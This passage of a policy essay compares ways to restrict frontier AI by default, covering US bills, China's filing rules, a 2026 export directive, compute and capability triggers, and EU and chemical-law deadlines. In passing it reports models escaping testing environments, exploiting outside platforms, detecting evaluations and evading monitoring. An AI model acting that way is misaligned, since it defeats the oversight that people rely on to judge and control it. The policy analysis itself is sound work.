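The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is much milder. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model the size of GPT-4 would fall under the Sanders–Casar pause but not under this bill.

Every covered developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials such as the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. Fennick could therefore let its own staff use the model indefinitely.

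Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met required safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria. The department would test the model, including by having experts attack its safeguards, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks. Even if the report found that the model could help terrorists make a weapon, the developer could release it the next day without breaching the bill. The developer only has to take part in the testing, much as a factory can satisfy a general waste permit by submitting a notice. Handing over a model's weights is far more intrusive than submitting a notice, but officials have no power to refuse approval in either case.

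The penalty is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. One day's fine would at least equal California's maximum for a reporting failure. Developers can be fined for refusing to take part in the programme as well as for unlawful deployment, and anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run counts as a developer. Fennick could therefore be fined for staying out of the programme during training, even though the bill doesn't forbid the training itself.

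The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, but it sets no later starting date for the ban on deployment. Fennick could not join the programme before it existed, so the bill, read literally, would forbid the release until then. A court might instead decide that nobody has a duty to join a programme before it opens, and let Fennick go ahead. The second reading seems more likely because courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to do the impossible, but a developer facing a penalty of a million dollars a day might not want to rely on it.

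A similar problem would arise seven years later, when the programme would end unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause doesn't mention the prohibition, though the sponsors presumably meant both to end together. One more sentence in the bill would fix each problem.

The bill also makes its threshold hard to change. The secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. If Congress did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26 no matter how cheap computing became or how much developers improved their algorithms. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would instead have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year.

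Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is largely a way to gather evidence for a stricter law. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, with standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The bill is fairly close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that regulation should gather evidence first, but it would make access to the models compulsory. It is still in the commerce committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican U.S. senator, has since put sections with matching titles into a much broader draft bill that also covers children's online safety.

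### China's filing requirement

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes most public chatbots. The requirement depends on the kind of service and has no compute threshold. The measures don't cover research or internal company use, provided that the public in mainland China can't use the service. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally before it has to file.

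In China, the "filing" for generative AI works as an approval. The provider submits documents to a provincial office, officials review and test the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. The provider can't open the service to the public until then, so if the regulator never answers, the service stays off the market. Under some other Chinese rules, a filing is only a notice. Companies that use recommendation algorithms, for example, may file within ten working days after launch.

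A technical standard published in 2024 set fairly concrete conditions for lifting the restriction. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first listed risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company that launches without filing can face a warning, an order to correct the breach and the suspension of its service.

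The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that only build on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration. These numbers are good evidence that a government can require approval before release without halting its AI industry, but weak evidence about how well approval would work for catastrophic risks. It is much easier for an official to judge whether a chatbot's answer about a political leader is acceptable than whether a model would resist being shut down.

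### Eighteen days of export control

The US government has put a similar restriction on particular models without a new AI law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

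The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. The department doesn't publish these letters. This one was unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

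Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The law firm considers both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

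The government's letter targeted foreign users, but Anthropic had no feasible way to block only them at short notice. It disabled both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks. A default limit can easily turn out stricter than its wording when a company has no practical way to separate forbidden uses from permitted ones.

Anthropic also disputed the reason for the restriction. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But a company that doesn't know the reasons for a restriction has little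 idea what evidence would end it, whereas Fennick at least knows from its statute that it must submit a safety plan.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. The same day another AI developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. As far as anyone has reported, that developer had received no such order. The episode resembles the gnatcatcher negotiations in California, where the prospect of a harsh restriction led people to cooperate before the government imposed it.

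The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown of Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for the two models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin to restore access the next day, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The withdrawal set no general standard for the next model.

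Anthropic could lawfully offer both models abroad until the letter arrived. After that, it needed a licence to do so, however long the department took to decide. The power to send the letter was therefore default-off, but the restriction the letter imposed was default-on. A law can combine the two deliberately, by leaving most models unrestricted and requiring approval only for a model that raises suspicion. In June the combination was improvised, and one cabinet member decided which models to restrict, when, and on what terms.

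It was also a surprising step for this administration, which had earlier withdrawn its support for export controls on model weights. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have to send private, one-off directives of this kind.

### Notice periods and powers to block

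Other proposals let a developer release its model unless somebody intervenes. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government 21 days' access to a model before its release. If officials tested nothing in that time, Fennick could still release its model on the twenty-second day, unless another law stopped it. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires approval before every release.

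Anthropic published its own policy framework in the same month as the export directive, and it also does not call for general approval before release. In its statement on the directive, the company supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Such a process would have required the Commerce Department to explain its concerns in June. But it puts the burden of acting on the government, so a dangerous model would stay on the market while officials collected the necessary facts.

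A power to block differs most from the default-on bills when the government doesn't know anything is wrong. That power works if someone alerts officials to the danger, as a US company reportedly did in June, and they then act quickly. Approval before release doesn't require a tip, but officials need the staff and tests to reach a decision. So far Congress hasn't set a pass mark and, going by the figures AP reported for the federal testing centre, hasn't provided much money.

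### What each text allows when someone fails to act

The table shows how each text would apply to Fennick's model, assuming that the bills have become law and that the model is not superintelligent and has none of the six precursor characteristics. In the China example, Fennick wants to open a chatbot to the public there. The last row shows a power to block a release without any filing duty.

| Text | Fennick files nothing | Fennick files, but officials never decide | Nobody writes the rules |
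|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | May train and release, but may not build or upgrade data centres | The same: no official can lift the moratorium | The same, until Congress acts |
| Superintelligence bill, during the pause | May not train or release | May not train or release: a filing cannot end the pause | May not train or release, for as long as this lasts |
| Superintelligence bill, after the pause | May not release | May not release | Cannot arise: the pause continues until rules exist |
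| Risk Evaluation Act | May train, but faces fines for not taking part; may not release | May release if it has taken part and supplied what officials asked for | Unclear if the testing programme does not exist |
| China's filing requirement | May train, but may not open the service | May train, but may not open the service | Does not arise: the rules are in force |
| June 2026 export directive, if it applied to Fennick | May not give foreigners access | May not give foreigners access | May not give foreigners access: the letter needs no further rules |
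| Secure AI Act | May not release without giving access | May release after 21 days | Unclear if no office is ready to receive access |
| Power to block unsafe releases | May release | May release | May release |

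## What should trigger the restriction, and on what date?

A calendar date is the most reliable way to start a default-on restriction, because anyone can check it and no company can change it by training or testing its models differently. But a date doesn't determine which models the restriction covers. Lawmakers mostly use training compute for that, and compute has become a poor guide to which models are powerful. Measured capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is harder to verify. A trigger based on incidents works only after something has gone wrong.

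Fixed dates also have a weakness, because they can be postponed. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI six days before they were due to apply, after other bodies failed to finish the preparatory work.

### Dates and incidents

If a statute sets a start date of 1 January 2028, then Fennick, its rivals and any court know when the limit begins. Fennick can lobby the legislature to move the date or hurry to finish its work beforehand, but it can't hide the date or dispute whether it has arrived. A date also stays just as clear over time. But the legislature may misjudge when dangerous models will arrive, and if they arrive in 2027, a restriction that starts in 2028 will be too late.

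An event trigger applies the restriction when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer to withdraw any model that escapes from its testing environment until the developer has shown that it fixed the cause. But the developer will usually be the first to see the escape, and perhaps the only one. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants to cut the state's main reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

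Those protections would matter more if reporting an escape automatically took a product off the market. Staff would have a reason to call an escape a configuration error or to avoid looking hard for escapes, and a rival might try to provoke one.

Event triggers also work less well once the event becomes common. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A trigger that covered every escape would have fired repeatedly, and legislators would have been tempted to raise the threshold. The panel proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. It didn't propose an automatic trigger, so both powers would be default-off.

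The completion of a new model is a more practical trigger because a developer can hardly miss it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The limit would begin and end without any official's decision, so if the agency did nothing, the work could go ahead after the initial period. Someone would also have to decide what "much more capable" means.

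### The 10^26 threshold

A developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance. The number of operations is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's maximum speed, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the length of the run. If Fennick uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that speed and trains for 90 days, it will use about 3×10^26 operations.

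A regulator with access to a data centre's records could check how many chips ran and when. The regulator would find it harder to check how efficiently they ran, or how much of their time went to this model rather than to other experiments. People without those records make worse estimates. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

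Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic had suggested otherwise in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a passage by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had already broken the pattern of ever larger training runs by using less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

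A law that applies only above 10^26 operations doesn't cover some of the world's strongest models. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without giving the government access to them. Fennick's statute would have let Anthropic train and release them without an approved plan.

The effect on California's SB 53 is less drastic, because some of its duties apply to the company. A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, and if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. Anthropic presumably still has to publish one if any of its models crossed the threshold. But SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model, and this duty doesn't apply to models below the threshold.

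A lower threshold would catch more of these models, along with many weaker ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undermines the comparison with 10^27, but not the objection about small developers. A start-up with mediocre methods might use 2×10^26 operations to train a weaker model than Anthropic can train with half as many, so any threshold low enough to cover Anthropic's model would also cover the start-up's.

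The problem gets worse with time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. Fennick's 3×10^26 model would need only 10^26 operations a year later. The statute covers only runs of *more* than 10^26, so Fennick could lawfully train an equally capable model by waiting a year. To keep covering models that capable, the threshold would have to fall to about 3×10^25 after one more year and 1×10^25 after two.

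Somebody therefore needs the power to change the threshold, and the law should specify what happens if they don't use it. SB 53 is weak on updating its definitions. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a large developer, one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A state department will recommend updates to the definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them.

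The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, handled an agency's failure to act better. It would have let an agency replace the compute thresholds from 2027, but the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency did so. The law would therefore still have applied to somebody, even though the threshold might have been out of date.

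Lawmakers can also use compute as only one of several tests. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists training above 10^26 operations, "or the adjusted threshold" set by a new commission, among six measures of a company's scale. The others include a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI. A highly efficient developer would find it hard to score low on every measure. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the initiative also requires a company's systems to exceed a capability threshold that the commission would define. If the commission never defined it, it would be unclear which companies the law covered.

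### Triggers based on what a model can do

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure somewhere between compute and capability. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. This would be a voluntary default-on restriction, triggered by loss and lifted once monitoring had improved.

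Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer can also measure it during training. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. Kaplan's figures show how much this matters. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
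|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A restriction that began when loss fell below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, a stronger model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are also hard to compare across companies, because they use different data and different software for splitting text into pieces.

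Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capabilities after training, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei similarly prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He doesn't specify the thresholds, which an agency such as CAISSI would set, but developers couldn't train or deploy models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

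Nobody has yet shown that such thresholds are reliable enough for this legal role. In 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations weren't on track to play the role policymakers expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A test that every leading model passes can no longer show which is the most capable, so the agency has to keep replacing its tests.

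Developers control much of the evidence too. Fennick could test its model without the best tools, or stop testing once it got a convenient result. Models can increasingly detect evaluations, so a good result may not predict their behaviour elsewhere. Outside auditors help, but a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

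Anthropic's experience shows that whether a capability trigger has been met can be a matter of interpretation. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and the findings to mean that the company had already crossed that threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis later. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted the work partly for safety, since a full account might help others speed up. A regulator would still need to see the unredacted version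 before it could enforce anything.

A capability trigger suits release and internal use better than training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If the limit begins only when an agency finds that a model has crossed a threshold, an untested model stays unrestricted.

A law can use compute to decide which developers must provide evidence of safety, and capability to decide which may proceed. Every model above a fairly low compute threshold would count as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise. A small developer would then face a set of tests rather than a ban, provided that someone reviewed the results promptly. The EU AI Act already does something similar for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission may give a smaller model the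 same designation if its capabilities are comparable.

### Splitting the work

Every numerical threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If Fennick's statute counted each training run separately, Fennick could pretrain a model with 9×10^25 operations, have a subsidiary continue the training with another 9×10^25, and finish with 9×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total would be 2.7×10^26, but no single run would reach the threshold.

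Cumulative counting addresses the simple version of this. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run, and it combines the revenue of affiliated companies. The AI Act's explanatory text also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Otherwise a developer could have one model write billions of worked examples and then train a second model on them with fairly little compute.

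A developer can also start from a model that somebody else has trained and published. SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least a set amount of compute, at a cost of more than $10 million. This rule is sensible, but it would have relied on developers to assess their own costs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit the share of their total computing power that goes to improving capabilities. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power among uses such as serving customers, improving capabilities and other research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

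Companies couldn't avoid a cap like this by dividing a project into smaller runs, because all the runs count towards the same total. They would probably try to relabel the work instead. An experiment that makes a model more reliable could plausibly count as safety research, customer service or capability research, and the auditor would have to decide which label applies.

### How the EU's date moved

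The AI Act bars companies from putting a high-risk AI system on the EU market without a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk purposes include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

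For most of these purposes, the provider assesses the system itself. It documents the system, checks it against the requirements and signs a declaration. It can then sell the system without waiting for an authority to respond. The restriction stays in place if the provider does nothing, but a slow regulator can't keep a product off the market. The rules for biometric systems are stricter. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied official technical standards, and otherwise an outside body must do the assessment. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a lift, generally goes through the product's existing safety checks.

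The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Both dates depended on European standards bodies turning broad phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into technical specifications, and on member states appointing supervisory authorities by August 2025. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and many member states were late.

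Providers could still have complied while the standards were missing. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but it may also show this in another way. But without a standard, a company that made CV software would have had to guess what an authority would later accept, and could have been fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it guessed wrong.

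On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems apply six months after it decided that adequate standards and guidance were available, and the rules for AI in products twelve months after that decision. If the decision came late or never, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have brought in the stand-alone rules on 1 September, three months before the latest possible date.

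The European Parliament and the member states kept the backstop dates but dropped the link to standards. They failed to reach a deal in April 2026 but agreed in May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the official summary in its record of the vote, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place (European Parliament, 2026). The amending regulation, dated 8 July, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

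The stand-alone rules will start sixteen months late, on a date that no longer depends on the standards. If the standards are still unfinished in autumn 2027, companies will face the same uncertainty as before, and they will have a precedent for asking for more time. The postponement also favored companies that counted on it over those that spent money early to prepare for August 2026.

The Commission's floating date would have reflected the rules' dependence on preparatory work, but it would have weakened the pressure to finish that work. Companies that must comply with the standards also supply many of the experts who write them, and would have had little reason to hurry before the backstop date. A fixed date avoids this problem and is easier to plan for. But it only works if legislators are willing to let it take effect even when the preparatory work isn't done.

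They will find that easier if the law includes a simpler requirement that doesn't depend on anyone else's work. The AI Act could have said that, until standards existed, a provider of CV software would comply by testing for a short list of specified errors and publishing the results. American hazardous-waste law used staged deadlines, with consequences set in advance, for a similar purpose. For frontier AI, the statute could specify a minimum safety plan that would apply from the start date unless the regulator had replaced it with something better.

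### Two dates for chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, gives each substance on its authorisation list two dates. The first is the latest application date, by which a company must apply to be sure it can keep using the substance. The second is the sunset date, at least 18 months later, after which nobody may use the substance or sell it for use without authorisation, unless the use is exempt. For DEHP, a plastic softener that can harm fertility, the latest application date was 21 August 2013 and the sunset date was 21 February 2015.

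A company that applies in time may continue after the sunset date until the Commission decides on its application, so it doesn't have to stop because officials are slow. A company that applies late may still get an authorisation, but if the decision hasn't come by the sunset date, it must stop and wait. Officials have to put a substance on the list before any of this applies, so REACH is default-off until the listing and default-on afterwards.

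The same design could work for AI. Suppose Fennick's statute kept 1 January 2028 as the sunset date and added 1 July 2027 as the latest application date. Suppose also that the statute affects three rivals, Marlow, Tessary and Odell, and that the authority has decided nothing by the sunset date.

| Developer | Situation and application | Position on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fennick | Already offers a model above the threshold; applies on 20 June 2027 | May keep offering that model |
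| Marlow | Already offers a similar model; applies in September 2027 | Must withdraw it until the authority approves its plan |
| Tessary | Already offers a similar model; never applies | Must withdraw it |
| Odell | Has no such model; applies on 20 June 2027 to train its first | May not start training |

The chemicals law allows 18 months, but an AI application filed that early, in mid-2026, might describe a model that its developer had since replaced. Six months is much shorter but would still leave the authority time for its 90-day review and a round of questions.

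Odell's treatment is stricter than REACH, which lets any timely applicant proceed while its application is pending. A factory that keeps using a plastic softener does roughly what it did the year before, but an AI developer with the same right could apply in June 2027 with a thin plan, then train larger and larger models while the authority reviewed the plan. The statute would therefore have to limit the right to models already on the market, in their existing form, and to applications that were complete when submitted. Fennick's new 3×10^26 training run would have to wait for approval, just like Odell's.

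### Rushing, and models that already exist

If companies know the date in advance, they have time to act before it. This is useful if they use the time to prepare safety plans, but harmful if they use it to release products early. Their choice depends largely on how the law treats models that already exist.

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to most systems that were on the market before the rules' start date, unless their design later changes significantly. When the EU postponed the start date for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, it moved this cut-off too. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

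A temporary exemption gives companies less incentive to rush a launch before the cutoff than a permanent one does. The EU also requires providers of AI that generates images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while later ones had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A company that launched on 1 August instead of 2 August therefore gained four months. Four months is hardly worth rushing an unfinished product for, but a permanent exemption might be.

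The Sanders–Casar pause has a more serious version of this problem. It would start on enactment and bar developers from deploying covered systems they hadn't yet released. Congress takes months to pass a bill and does so in public, so developers with finished models would have a strong reason to release them before the final vote, perhaps with less testing than planned.

Training runs raise a similar question. If Fennick's statute exempted any run that began before 1 January 2028, Fennick could start one on 31 December and keep adding to it for two years. The data centre moratorium avoids this by covering construction already under way, but that leaves buildings half-finished. For AI training, a law could let existing runs continue only up to the amount of compute the developer had declared beforehand.

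Legislators could remove most of the incentive to rush releases by setting the cut-off for exemptions in the past, such as the date of the bill's introduction. The restriction would then cover any model released after that date once it took effect, so a developer would gain only a few months of sales by hurrying. Companies would complain, with some justification, that they had to plan around a bill that might never pass.

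Refusing any exemption would avoid the rush to qualify for one but would force developers to withdraw models that hospitals, banks and millions of other customers already use. A temporary exemption is usually better. Developers could keep existing models available for, say, a year, making security repairs but not major upgrades. They would have to apply for approval within the first six months. The repair rule needs careful wording, because developers can use the same fine-tuning methods to fix a flaw or to make a model considerably more capable.

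## How strict should the default limit be?

A default limit should usually be mild enough for a government to keep in force for years, because nobody knows how long it will take to make frontier models safe. Governments are unlikely to keep a very severe limit that long. A severe limit makes more sense when the danger is immediate and the developer could fix the problem within weeks. But if a limit barely affects a developer, the developer has little reason to write a good safety plan to get the limit lifted.

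### Six limits, from mild to severe

The table applies six limits to Fennick. The durations are rough judgements of how long one country could sustain each limit without an agreement that also binds foreign developers.

| Limit | What Fennick may not do | How long a government could probably keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use a new model to help build its successor for the first 75 days | Indefinitely |
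| Ban on one use | Let a model carry out AI research without human supervision | Indefinitely |
| Cap on growth | Increase its research computing by more than 20 per cent a year | Several years |
| Cap at the present level | Train a model more capable than its current best | Six months to a year |
| Halt to new training | Start any training run above the threshold | A few months |
| Withdrawal | Offer its existing models to anyone | Days or weeks |

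A waiting period stops a developer from building on a model before anyone has studied it. The developer loses fairly little because it can sell the model in the meantime, but this also means the waiting period does nothing about customers who misuse the model.

A ban on one use targets a particular harm and leaves other uses alone. The EU has banned social scoring and several other uses of AI since February 2025, with no end date. Defining the use is the hard part. If the law requires human supervision of AI research, for example, Fennick could have an engineer approve a hundred experiments at once without reading them.

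A cap on growth delays dangerous capabilities without ruling any of them out. In September, Amodei (2026) asked for something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A cap would also slow progress in medicine and everything else that uses the models, but a country could probably bear that while its products kept improving. A cap on computing alone is weak because algorithms improve too. If better algorithms tripled the value of each chip every year, a developer that added 20 per cent more computing in a year would end up with the equivalent of 3.6 times as much.

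A cap at the present level keeps out abilities that nobody has seen yet or would think to test for. Fennick could still train a cheaper or more reliable version of its best model. The main drawback is losing whatever stronger models would have achieved, and foreign competition limits how long a country will accept that loss. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. thezvi thinks the American lead is longer and that the government has other ways to slow China down.

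A halt to new training is easier to define, because officials can count chips instead of measuring capability. But it also stops Fennick from training a safer replacement for a flawed model, and a short halt achieves little if research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled Anthropic's decision to put off one training run by six weeks. The median estimate was that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The delay is short because researchers keep improving their methods during the halt, then train a better model when it ends.

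Withdrawal deals with a dangerous model that is already in use, but it takes a working product away from everyone who uses it. The June 2026 export directive, which lasted 18 days, did this to two Anthropic models. Delaying a release is less disruptive because nobody depends on the product yet. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that June, but by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes. Both episodes were short, but this doesn't prove that the government couldn't have held out longer, since officials may simply have been satisfied.

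### A good plan or a waiver

Suppose a thorough safety plan would cost Fennick $30 million more than a thin one and win approval six months sooner. Fennick gains by writing the thorough plan only if the limit costs it more than $5 million a month. A ban on some minor use might cost less than that, but a halt to training could easily cost more. If Fennick has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each and no other work for them, it loses about $144 million a month.

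Ending that halt six months early is worth $864 million to Fennick, whether the authority approves its plan or a minister grants it a waiver. Under a stricter limit, Fennick will therefore spend more on safety evidence, but also more on lobbying. Its customers and investors, who have no safety plans of their own to improve, will lobby too.

Mild rules can give companies little reason to do more than the minimum. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy, and suspects that an unwilling company could easily game any required risk report. Since California doesn't require approval, a better document wouldn't get a product to market any sooner.

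A legislature can reduce the tension by making approval the easier way to get the limit lifted. It could tell developers exactly what evidence to provide, pay for enough reviewers, and confine waivers to narrow emergencies. It could also let developers put their chips to other uses during the restriction. This makes the limit less costly and so easier to keep in place, but weakens the developer's reason to seek approval quickly.

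### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At one end, models help with routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He suggests using the waiting period to draw a line between the two. It would end after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it, so the limit would lapse if the agency did nothing.

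Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. This limit also expires if no one acts. The company may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

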